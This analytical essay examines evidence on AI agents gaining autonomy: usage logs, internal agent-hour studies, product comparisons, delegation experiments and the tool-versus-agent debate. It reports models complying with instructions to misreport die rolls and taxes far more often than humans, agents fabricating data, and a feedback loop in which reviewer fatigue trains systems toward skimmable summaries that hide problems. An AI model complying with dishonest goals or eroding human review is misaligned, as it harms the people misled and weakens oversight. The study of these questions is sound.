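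The 73% may be too high or too low. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, for example because the text included a message that an agent was only moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. But some customers may have a person review an agent's work later, which Anthropic can't see. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler, where their involvement would probably matter more.

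The 0.8% is a share of tool calls, and agents make many harmless calls for each one that matters, so the share of agents or tasks that include an irreversible step could be much higher. If the shop owner's invoice agent looked up 120 records and then emailed one customer each time it ran, about 0.8% of its actions would be irreversible, but every run would include one. Anthropic could not measure the share of tasks with an irreversible step because it had no reliable way to group calls into tasks.

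These API records also contain some of the few signs of always-on agents. The groups of actions that Claude rated most autonomous included routine checks on whether a computer system was healthy, monitoring email for urgent business messages, sending meeting reminders and trading cryptocurrency. An agent normally does this kind of work without waiting for a new request. Claude rated most of it low-risk, with the system checks at 1.1 out of 10. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

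The records show that some agents run without a person starting them, but not whether such agents are becoming more common, because the main data series leave them out. The turn lengths in Claude Code come from interactive sessions, and the Codex running times exclude turns that run as part of a batch script. So the evidence for growing autonomy mostly concerns work that a person started.

### Testing the deployment overhang

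Anthropic infers from these records that there is a "significant" deployment overhang, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they get. If so, autonomous use could grow quickly without better models, because users would only have to change their habits and settings.

One argument for the overhang is that the longest turns grew smoothly through several model releases. Anthropic reasons that each release should have produced a jump if capability alone determined how long Claude worked. This is weak evidence, because the series is a seven-day average and people need time to switch to a new model and find out what it can do. A sudden gain in capability could therefore still appear as a gradual rise. A better model may also finish the same job sooner, which would shorten turns even as capability rose.

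Anthropic also compares turn lengths with a test by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this figure and its own 42 minutes are not directly comparable. The difference between them doesn't measure the overhang, because METR's figure is human working time and Anthropic's is elapsed time. An agent might do five hours of human work in 42 minutes. Users may also have good reason to supervise an agent on tasks it fails half the time.

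Claude Code use by Anthropic's own staff provides a third piece of evidence. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic released new models during those months, and staff may have intervened less because the models had improved. If so, the decline would not show that staff were intervening more than they needed to in August.

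Comparing people who had access to similar models at the same time is more informative. In January 2026, OpenAI's engineers already did more than half of their AI use through Codex, while its legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. Codex's share of AI use in such departments reached about 20% by early April and then 75% within a month. Johnston and colleagues report that tools improved over this period and that OpenAI ran training sessions and a broader campaign to get staff to use Codex. They argue that if capability alone determined adoption, groups with the same model would use it in similar ways. Such a fast rise suggests that habits and a lack of training had been limiting use.

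More delegation is evidence of an overhang only if the delegated work goes well, and the Codex records don't measure the quality of the lawyers' results. A new user who turned on automatic approval might also do worse than an experienced one with the same model, because she would be slower to notice mistakes. How much autonomy a model can handle depends partly on who is checking its work, so no single number can describe the overhang.

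Some of the apparent gap may not be unused autonomy. Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for these stops was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Another 13% were to clarify a vague request, and 12% were to ask for passwords or access. Permission to continue is little help when the user hasn't said which of two designs they want. Wider permissions would remove some stops, such as those for access and the 11% that ask for approval, but Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and changing only the settings wouldn't undo that training.

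An overhang probably exists in software, where users can test what an agent produces. Its size is unknown, and the case for one is weaker in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take nearly as much expertise as writing it.

### Six agent hours for every employee hour

The highest figures for autonomous work come from inside Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combined personnel and usage records with staff surveys and 17 interviews. It found that by August 2026, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The ratio was 19 to one in the research organization, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary.

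The results depend heavily on how hours are counted. Park explains that the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each employee and added up the time of all subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a job. An agent that splits a task among ten subagents for an hour therefore adds ten hours. The researchers excluded waits of more than 30 minutes, but if they counted shorter ones, some of the agents' hours were spent waiting for people. Agent hours also include work that nobody would otherwise have done. In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic found that 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed minor annoyances of the kind people said they would normally put off.

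A ratio of six to one equals 48 agent hours per employee per working day, which seems hard to reconcile with the 2.5 hours for the median OpenAI employee two months earlier. Differences in counting and rapid growth may explain part of the gap. The Anthropic figure is also an average, which a few people running dozens of agents can raise far above the typical level. OpenAI's employees at the 99th percentile, who had 71 agent hours a day, would also raise an average there.

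Accounts differ on when agent hours first passed human hours. The Fortune article *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives March 2026. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news summary from 华尔街见闻, also gives March and adds that the count combined agents directed by employees with agents running on their own. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, gives May. March is more likely, because Bot Mutiny's account is third-hand and gets the publication date wrong by almost a week. May could be when employee-directed agents alone overtook people, but that is a guess. The March crossover and the August ratio use different definitions, so they are not comparable on the same graph.

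More agent time came with more output. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who took up agents with 74 who had not, tracking each person month by month. Engineers added much more code after they took up agents. Code that agents wrote was no more likely to be deleted or reversed than code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. This finding supports the idea of an overhang better than turn lengths do, because it gives some evidence of quality. But engineers chose which work to delegate, and they may have begun using agents just as they started projects that needed a lot of code.

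The same study found that human attention had become the bottleneck, with agents in interactive sessions spending about 80% of the time waiting for a person. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), a software engineer's commentary, lists how many hours employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week: 12 for marketing and communications staff, 43 for finance, and 424 for engineering and research, more than twice the hours in a week. Much of that text may not need reading, but engineers cannot be checking all of it. An engineer who nominally approves an agent's work may in practice see only a small sample.

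Hochstein also points out that the study does not examine whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs much less than an idle employee, so the waiting is a problem only if faster replies would have produced something useful. Agents also do a poor job of separating urgent requests from minor ones, and one engineer compared them to children who treat an unopened juice box as just as urgent as a bleeding finger.

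Employees have responded by managing agents instead of doing the tasks themselves. They write standing instructions, build dashboards and assign agents to review other agents' work or sort their requests. This "meta-work" grew from 10% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Some of it leaves fewer decisions to people. If one agent decides which of another's questions a human should answer, the agents become more autonomous without any change to the model.

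Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing. Anthropic was expected to list its shares as soon as November, and a company in that position benefits from showing that its product can transform a workplace. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to want the data, which Anthropic has not released. The study's findings give more support to the objection about framing. The study describes employees as "a thin layer atop a growing contingent of AI agents", yet the agents spend most of their sessions waiting for employees to reply.

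### An early view or a special case

OpenAI and Anthropic both present their own staff's use of AI as a preview of how it may be used elsewhere. Johnston and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that OpenAI's own use in the second half of 2025 looked much like use in outside organizations in June 2026, with engineers well ahead of everyone else. This suggests that outside organizations are six months to a year behind OpenAI.

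Changes in hiring support the same conclusion. At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and managers began to put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies are all Anthropic's customers, so they can't represent the whole economy, but the slowdown in hiring is not confined to AI developers. Hochstein concludes from Anthropic's hiring that managers appear to trust agents with the well-defined tasks that junior engineers used to do, but not yet to work as independently as a senior engineer.

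Other features of these workplaces will not spread so easily. OpenAI's staff can use as much AI as they like, and extra use costs them almost nothing. An outside company that pays for each agent will not run five of them on work of doubtful value. OpenAI's employees also know the models unusually well and share what they learn, while other organizations have to settle permissions and security before they can give an agent access to their files. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that one Anthropic employee described pressure to "use Claude for everything". Few other employers would push their staff so hard to use one supplier's product.

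Data from legal departments can test how closely other organizations follow OpenAI's adoption of Codex. In June 2026, the average legal user outside OpenAI got 1.9% of her tokens from Codex, about the same share as OpenAI's own lawyers in January. OpenAI's lawyers became heavy users roughly four months later. If outside lawyers adopted Codex at the same pace, they would have used it for most of their AI work by autumn 2026. If their share was still below 10% by then, free access and the internal campaign probably mattered more to adoption at OpenAI than the product did.

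For now, agent use by AI company staff is a reasonable preview of agent use at software firms that give their engineers cheap access and encourage them to delegate. It is a poor guide to how fast other workplaces will change, and an even poorer guide to people using AI at home, fewer than 1% of whom had used Codex in the previous month.

### What public code can confirm

Coding agents often leave traces in public projects on GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share code. For example, a line in a change may name the agent as co-author. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Although this figure comes from an AI company, outsiders can repeat a count of public projects. They can't do that for turn lengths or agent hours, which come from companies' private logs.

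The doubling is good evidence that the growth of agents is not just a result of how OpenAI and Anthropic measure their own customers. It is smaller than the fivefold growth in Codex users, but the two are compatible, because a product can take users from its rivals and a project with agent activity counts only once, however many more people start using agents on it. For the same reason, the GitHub share is a poor measure of how much of a project's code agents write. It also misses private code and any agent work whose traces users have removed.

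A public change to a program also can't show how much autonomy the agent had, since it looks the same whether the programmer approved every edit or read none of them. Researchers need records of whole sessions to see that. Johnston and colleagues describe SWE-chat (Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real coding-agent sessions that comes from open-source developers rather than an AI company's logs. The developers differed widely in how they worked with agents and often corrected them.

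## What happens when the same work is done through a different product

People who use Claude Code delegate more of their work than people who use chat, but the two groups only partly overlap, and they do different work. A programmer fixing bugs would probably delegate more than a student revising for an exam, whichever product they used. To learn whether the product itself changes how people work with AI, researchers have to compare the same work done through different products, and ideally assign the products at random.

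### Blog posts in chat and in Claude Code

In June 2026 Anthropic grouped sessions by the main thing Claude produced, such as a translation or an app, and compared its products within each group using its five-point autonomy rating. The comparison did not use random assignment. Calculations and translations rated low because the request largely determines the answer. Websites, games and presentations rated high because Claude had to choose among many possibilities.

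For 26 of the 31 kinds of output, Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, which Anthropic grouped together. The average difference was 0.37 points on a five-point scale. About a third of it arose because people make different things in Claude Code. The rest, roughly 0.25 points, arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when making the same kind of thing. By comparison, Anthropic's average rating for chat rose by only 0.03 points in the three months to February 2026.

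According to Anthropic, people who wanted a blog post or article asked for much the same thing in chat or Cowork as in Claude Code. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model, though better models could explain some of the difference. Opus, its more capable model, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only sessions that ran on the less capable Sonnet, Claude Code still rated 0.26 points higher.

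The 0.26-point gap may partly reflect differences in what people were making, since Anthropic reports its adjustments for output and for model separately. If output accounted for a third of the Sonnet gap too, about 0.17 points would remain for the same kind of work on the same model. But Cowork is also an agent, so counting it with chat probably understates the gap.

Neither adjustment accounts for users choosing the product themselves. A marketer with a finished outline and notes can give Claude Code one prompt and get her article, while someone who hasn't worked out what she thinks may open a chat because she wants the 13 rounds. Anthropic's survey suggests that the choice reflects people's habits. Women's share of sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower than men's, even after Anthropic accounted for occupation, and their share of automated sessions was 7.3 points lower.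 If people who like to delegate pick Claude Code, it will seem to cause delegation even if its design has no effect on how much they delegate.

Claude Code's design probably accounts for some of the 0.37 points. It can open the notes, write the draft and save it without another message, which gives the user fewer chances to steer. But people chose which product to use, so these sessions can't show how much the design contributes.

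### Near-identical requests at Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a conversational product called Search and an agent called Computer, which carries out tasks from start to finish. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of sessions, one in each product, that opened with nearly the same query. They treat these pairs as natural experiments, in which events outside the researchers' control produce something close to a fair comparison. They report that the AI worked on its own for 26 minutes per session in Computer and 33 seconds in Search, so about 47 times as long in Computer.

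Matching on the opening query has an advantage over matching on the output, because a person writes the query before the product can influence the session. A vague request for help with a household budget might produce an explanation in chat and a working spreadsheet in an agent, and a study that matched on output would never compare the two.

Still, people can want different things when they type the same words. Someone who asks Search to compare three suppliers may want a quick impression before a meeting, while someone who asks Computer may want a report to send to her manager. Some people may also turn to Computer after Search gives them a thin answer, which would give it more of the hard cases. If the two products ran on different models, the matching doesn't correct for that either.

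The 26 minutes also reflect the product more than its users, since someone willing to let Search work for half an hour had no way to make it do so. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the same request can lead to very different amounts of autonomous work depending on the product, but weaker evidence that the agent made anyone more willing to delegate.

Johnston and colleagues, summarising the study, add that Computer shortened completion times and widened the range of tasks people attempted. But tasks that people would try only with an agent have no counterpart in Search, so the matched pairs leave out the work for which Computer may have made the most difference.

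Handing more of the work to AI can slow people down. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared how people and agents carried out 16 long, realistic tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. The human workers used AI tools in about a quarter of the activities studied. Those who fitted AI into their existing way of working became 24.3% more efficient, while automating with AI slowed people down by 17.7%, largely because they had to check and debug the results. Agents working alone finished at least 88% faster than people but did worse work, and some made up data. The agents of 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown may have shrunk or disappeared since. The workers also chose how to use AI, which raises the same doubt as the choice between chat and Claude Code.

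### Telling a machine what to want

Random assignment removes that doubt. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used it to vary how people give a machine its instructions in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature. They ran 13 experiments, most of them built on a standard test of honesty. A participant rolls a die in private ten times and reports each result. She earns one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on up to six cents, so she can earn more by lying without being caught.

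The first experiment randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them through one of three interfaces.

| How the participant reported | What she had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Report each roll | about 95% |
| Machine with rules | State which number to report for each of the six results | about 75% |
| Machine trained on examples | Choose one of three sets of example reports, from honest to always reporting a 6 | about 50% |
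| Machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A participant who wants to cheat with rules has to write down that a 2 should become a 6, whereas with the dial she only has to turn it towards profit and the machine generates the false report. Köbis and colleagues argue that people hold back from cheating partly to avoid seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them get the money without seeing themselves that way. They had expected people to be about as honest with the rules interface as when reporting in person, but honesty dropped from 95% to 75%. Perhaps handing over the reporting makes lying easier even when the instruction is explicit.

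The percentages are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers had to define honesty differently for each interface. A participant who turned the dial one notch towards profit did something milder than one who wrote a rule for every roll. But the main findings held when the researchers instead compared the size of the reported rolls, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial.

In all three machine conditions, the machine reported all ten rolls without asking for approval. The conditions would look the same by the usual measures of autonomy, such as how long a system runs or how often a person steps in. They differed in how much of the method the participant had to spell out, and that was enough to change what people asked for. So a product can change what people ask for through how it takes instructions, as well as through its permissions.

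A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants decide whether to use the machine at all. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more of them would delegate when they could set a goal or choose examples. About half delegated whichever interface they had, and those who did were about as dishonest as the people in the first experiment. The goal dial changed what people delegated but did not lead more of them to delegate, which counts against the idea that easier interfaces steadily lead people to hand over more. However, participants could earn at most 60 cents, and reporting ten die rolls takes little effort, so people with a real workload have a stronger reason to delegate than they did.

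The settings page of the shop owner's invoice agent might require her to write rules for whom to contact, when, and in what words. Another version might have a single box where she enters the goal of reducing late payments. An owner who would never write "threaten legal action we don't intend to take" might enter that goal and not look too closely at how the agent gets results. The experiment's findings on die rolls may not carry over to debt collection, since her customers are people she knows and can lose. But the experiment shows how two products built on the same model could lead the same honest person to act differently.

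### Written instructions and obedient models

Most people instruct an AI in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues next asked 390 participants to write instructions for a human agent and for a machine agent. Participants said about 25% of their instructions asked for at least some cheating, close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. Outside raters put the figure at 40%. Having to write a sentence may restrain people much as having to write a rule does.

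In the die-roll task, people did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. There was a small difference in a tax version of the task, where participants owed 35% of their earnings to the Red Cross. They intended human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare 82.9%.

Human and AI agents differed much more. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time in the die-roll task, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. In the tax task, the models complied with roughly 60% of such instructions. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40%, even though refusing cost them money. The gap persisted when the researchers gave people the instructions meant for machines and gave machines the instructions meant for people, so subtle differences in wording did not cause it.

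The team then tested six guardrails by putting each of three messages in two different places. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little compared with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. The ban worked best when the researchers added it to the end of the user's instructions. This is awkward for anyone deploying an agent, because they can't write a separate ban for every way a user might want to cheat.

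All four models are old, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about the models people use now. The effect of the dial should last longer because it concerns how people behave. Even if a current model refuses an open request to lie, a user could still give it a goal that rewards lying without ever mentioning lying. Köbis and colleagues cite ride-sharing software with a profit goal that urged drivers to relocate and thereby create artificial surge pricing.

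People can also get dishonesty they never requested when they choose an agent by its record. In a further experiment, participants saw agents' past die reports before picking one, and they preferred dishonest agents. They were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent when it was a machine. Yet after trying the written-instruction tasks, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues suggest making that the default.

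### Markets in which agents trade for people

In the products compared so far, the person can step in, but in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) they could not. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee then got an agent with a budget of $100. The agents listed goods, haggled and closed deals on a Slack channel, and none consulted the employee it represented before agreeing. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

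Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Unlike a comparison of chat with Claude Code, this experiment keeps the product the same and varies only the model, which is assigned at random.

Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 through Haiku and $65 through Opus.

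Anthropic also reports that people with Haiku did not notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for that is weaker. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, or it could reflect a real preference that 28 people are too few to confirm. Participants also rated each deal's fairness on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant even-handed and each end meant that one side had been cheated. The ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. An average near 4 can mean that every deal seemed fair, or that deals seemed unfair in both directions and the ratings cancelled out.

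Instructions seemed to matter much less than the model. Some participants told their agents to bargain hard and others told theirs to be nice, but Anthropic found no significant effect on sales or prices after accounting for the aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The finding about instructions is less certain than the one about models, because participants chose their own instructions while Anthropic assigned the models at random.

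Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, addressed this weakness. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. People made no new decisions in these re-runs, so the results show how agents respond to different instructions but not how a person would revise her instructions after a bad trade.

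The agents' main handicap was how little information they had about the people they represented. Each participant also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic reasonably calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but an agent with that accuracy could still easily choose books its person didn't want. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

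The agent could have avoided that purchase by asking its owner a single question, but not by negotiating better. Whether an agent asks depends partly on how people deploy it, and Project Deal ruled out such questions in all four markets. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend that arrangement for real use. Since people couldn't approve deals in any of the markets, the experiment can't show how much their approval would have helped, or whether they would have kept reading offers after the first twenty.

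### Experiments that would separate the product from the model

Köbis and colleagues show that the form of an instruction can change what people ask a machine to do. Project Deal shows that a better model changes what people get when they are out of the loop. Neither study randomized whether a chatbot or an agent was used for the same piece of work, which is the choice that matters most for a shift towards autonomy. Anthropic's product comparison and the Perplexity study didn't either.

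To test this, researchers could run an experiment with people who need, say, a market report. They would randomly assign each person to a chat product or an agent, and separately to a weaker or stronger model. They would record how many decisions each person left to the AI and have experts grade the reports without knowing where they came from. A few weeks later, they would let everyone choose a product freely, to see whether using the agent had changed anyone's habits.

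Varying the product and the model together matters because their effects may not add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in chat leave 20% of decisions to the weaker model and 25% to the stronger one, while people with the agent leave 30% to the weaker model and 60% to the stronger one. Moving from the weaker model in chat to the stronger model in the agent raises the share by 40 points. If the model changes first, it accounts for 5 of those points and the product for 35. If the product changes first, it accounts for 10 and the model for 30. There is then no single figure for how much of the shift comes from deployment, because the stronger model has most of its effect only in the agent.

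Defaults would be easier to test than whole products. A company could randomly give new users an agent that asks before each action or one that asks only before irreversible ones. That would help to explain why experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often, since the usage records don't show whether people change with experience or whether those who approve automatically are more likely to keep using it. The same method could test the effect of who starts the work, by giving some users an agent that starts on a schedule and others one that waits for a request. None of the studies here varied this, and none randomly assigned people to work in teams with agents. Köbis and colleagues name such teams as a subject for future research.

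A field experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025), described by Johnston and colleagues, gives some reason to expect modest results at first. Workers who received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that the amount or mix of their tasks changed. The tool was an assistant, so an agent might have done more. But most of those workers' tasks presumably came from managers, colleagues and customers, and giving a worker a new product does not change what other people expect her to do herself.

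## Theoretical arguments for and against a drift towards autonomy

Experiments can show that a product changes what people hand over to AI, but not whether they will keep handing over more. Writers on AI were already arguing about this a decade before ChatGPT, when they asked whether an AI that only gives advice could remain as useful as one that acts.

### A tool that scores the options

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a research group that expected very capable AI to pursue goals of its own. He argued that advanced AI would probably work like Google Maps, which scores each possible route and shows the driver the best one. The driver can ignore the suggestion, and the software has no reason to trick her.

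Karnofsky described both tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, using a given set of data. A tool then explains the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all modern software, so they could build a very capable AI and leave out the execution.

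Producing an output and acting on it have turned out to be easy to separate. A developer can display a language model's output on a screen or pass it to a program that executes it, without changing the model. This also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent. Karnofsky's other main premise, that users could see how a tool reached its advice, has held up badly. A language model doesn't normally list the options with their scores, and its account of its reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer.

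By 2016 Karnofsky still thought tools had potential, but saw a greater risk that the approach would fail. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he then helped lead, he said that reinforcement learning might make agents much easier and faster to build than tools.

Karnofsky's original essay also described a gradual route from tool to agent. Some critics had objected that a tool would need to gather data, which is itself an action. He replied that the tool could propose what data to gather, and that people could stop reviewing particular kinds of proposal once the process had proved reliable. If people later stop reviewing proposals to send emails and make payments too, they will have an agent without anyone having intended to build one.

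### Why acting might beat advising

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tool AIs because they are worth more to their users and because the freedom to choose actions makes an AI more intelligent.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a process gets when one part of it speeds up. If a person's decisions take up half the time, a faster AI can at most double the speed of the process. As the AI gets faster, those decisions take up a larger share of the remaining time. At Anthropic, agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for people, so removing the waits would make those sessions up to five times as fast.

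How much that matters depends on how much the user gains from acting faster. A trading firm can lose a deal in a fraction of a second, so it can't have a person approve each trade. The shop owner gains almost nothing if a payment reminder goes out in four seconds instead of four hours.

Gwern also argues that people want results, and that advice is only a substitute. Someone who asks for directions wants to be at her destination without driving there. This argument is convincing for chores, but less so when the person is still working out what she wants or is trying to learn something. It also doesn't fit the chat records well, since people who had used Claude longer were less likely than newer users to hand over a complete task.

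Human checking can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves that the computer suggested. According to Gwern, from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. But chess has a fixed goal that can be fully programmed into the computer. An agent that negotiates for someone has to find out what that person wants, and in Anthropic's trading experiments the agents were limited mainly by how little information they had about this.

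In the argument about intelligence, Gwern counts as actions many of the choices a system makes while it learns or calculates, such as which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a problem and which examples to learn from. Choosing examples well can greatly reduce the data a system needs. Suppose a program has to find the point between 0 and 1 where an answer changes from no to yes, to within a thousandth. It needs roughly 1,000 random examples, but only about ten if it can choose each one, because each choice can halve the remaining range.

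Such choices help, but a program can pick its own training examples without being able to send an email. The argument therefore supports letting a system direct its own learning, which requires only a very small action space. It supports action in the outside world only where the system has to try things and learn from the results. Even then, developers can often let it practise in a simulation or on a copy of the software. AlphaGo first learned from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself, without needing to do anything other than play Go.

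Gwern gives a short proof that agents can always at least match tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, as a tool does, so having more options can't make it worse. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Buyers also need confidence that the agent will refrain from acting when it should. If they have to pay for monitoring, insurance or repairs for an agent, a tool can be the better purchase.

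### Predictors first, agents second

The post *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, written 11 years after Karnofsky's essay, credits him with partly foreseeing generative AI. But it concludes that Gwern seemed to be winning the argument, because developers were turning generative models into agents as fast as they could.

The development of language models supports both Karnofsky and Gwern. The models learned most of what they know by predicting existing text, which is close to what Karnofsky had in mind. This suggests that a system can become broadly capable without acting in the world. Gwern answers that people wrote the text while pursuing goals, so a model that learns to predict it also learns to imitate agents.

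Within months of GPT-4's release in 2023, developers of open-source projects such as AutoGPT tried to turn chat models into agents by running them in a loop with access to files (Quispe and Xu, 2026, *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*). The loops worked poorly. The best model of the time solved 1.96% of the problems in a test made of real software problems. By May 2025, models were solving more than 70% of a human-checked version of the test.

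As Gwern's economic premise implies, developers wanted agents before the models were good enough, and useful agents arrived only when the models improved. His stronger prediction, that agents would systematically displace tools, has not come true so far, since most people still use AI by chatting.

### What an approval is worth

Karnofsky expected people to drop reviews that had proved unnecessary, and Gwern expected them to drop reviews that slowed them down. A simple calculation covers both. Suppose an agent asks its user to approve an action. The approval pays for itself only if

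q × p × L > c

where q is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, p is the agent's error rate, L is the loss from an error and c is the cost of a review.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the shop owner needs a minute to check a payment reminder and values that minute at $0.50. The agent makes an error in 2% of reminders, and she catches 80% of those errors. If a bad reminder costs her $20, each review saves 0.8 × 0.02 × $20 = $0.32 on average. That is less than the review costs, so she stops checking. If a reminder goes to a large customer and an error would cost her $500, a review saves $8 on average, so she keeps checking.

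The loss at which a review breaks even is c ÷ (q × p), which rises as the agent improves.

| Agent's error rate | Approval pays if an error would cost more than |
|---|---|
| 2% | $31.25 |
| 0.5% | $125 |
| 0.1% | $625 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, she would also stop checking the $500 messages, because a review would save only $0.40. The better model has made the same approval a worse use of her time, even though she is no lazier or more trusting than before. In this case, improving the model directly changes how she deploys it. The effect could be smaller in practice, since people tend to give a better agent harder and more valuable jobs, which raises both p and L.

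She also has to know the agent's error rate, which she learns mostly by checking its work. Once she stops checking, she may not notice if an update makes the agent worse. Occasional spot checks would let her notice, with a fraction of the effort of approving everything.

The formula counts only her own losses. Suppose a wrong reminder costs her $20 and also does $100 of harm to the customer through wasted time and a damaged credit record. Each review would then prevent an average of $1.92 of harm and cost $0.50, but only $0.32 of the benefit would go to her, so she would stop reviewing. If the law made her compensate the customer, L would rise to $120 and she would start reviewing again. Liability rules can therefore change how much autonomy an agent gets even if the agent stays the same.

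It also assumes that errors are independent. With a 2% error rate, the agent would then get about one of its 50 daily reminders wrong. But a fault in the model or the accounts could make all 50 wrong on one day in 50. Although the error rate would still be 2%, she could lose many customers in a morning. A fault in the model could also affect thousands of other shops that use it.

A little checking is worth much more when errors cluster like this. If she reads one reminder each morning before the batch goes out, she has an 80% chance of catching a fault that would cost 50 × $20 = $1,000. The check costs $0.50 and saves an average of $16 a day, so approving every message and approving none are both poor choices here.

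### How reviewing wears out the reviewer

The calculation treats q as fixed, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents lowers it. A good reviewer needs to know the subject, pay attention and understand what the agent has done so far. Someone who only approves an agent's work gets less practice at the subject, and after a long run of harmless requests she gets used to clicking yes. This argument extends the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which an operator becomes less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine does more.

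In the shop owner's case, if fatigue cuts the share of errors she catches from 80% to 20%, the break-even loss at a 2% error rate rises from $31.25 to $125. She then has good reason to review fewer actions, because her reviews catch so few errors.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. Tired reviewers approve plans that read smoothly, so training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. These summaries make it harder for the next reviewer to notice a problem. This can happen without any developer intending it, as long as developers treat approval as evidence that the work was good.

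Each link in the loop is plausible, but the paper presents the loop as a risk and does not measure a whole cycle. Much of its evidence on declining skill comes from other kinds of automation or from people writing with chatbots, and some of it is developers' own complaints. Agents' errors may also fall faster than reviewers' attention. If an agent's error rate drops by a factor of ten while the reviewer's catch rate halves, fewer errors will usually get through than before. The reviewer's decline would matter most in unusual cases, where past error rates are also least reliable.

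The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. The paper also proposes remedies, such as having reviewers write down their own decision before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, and rotating people between tasks. Employers could measure q directly by planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether reviewers catch them.

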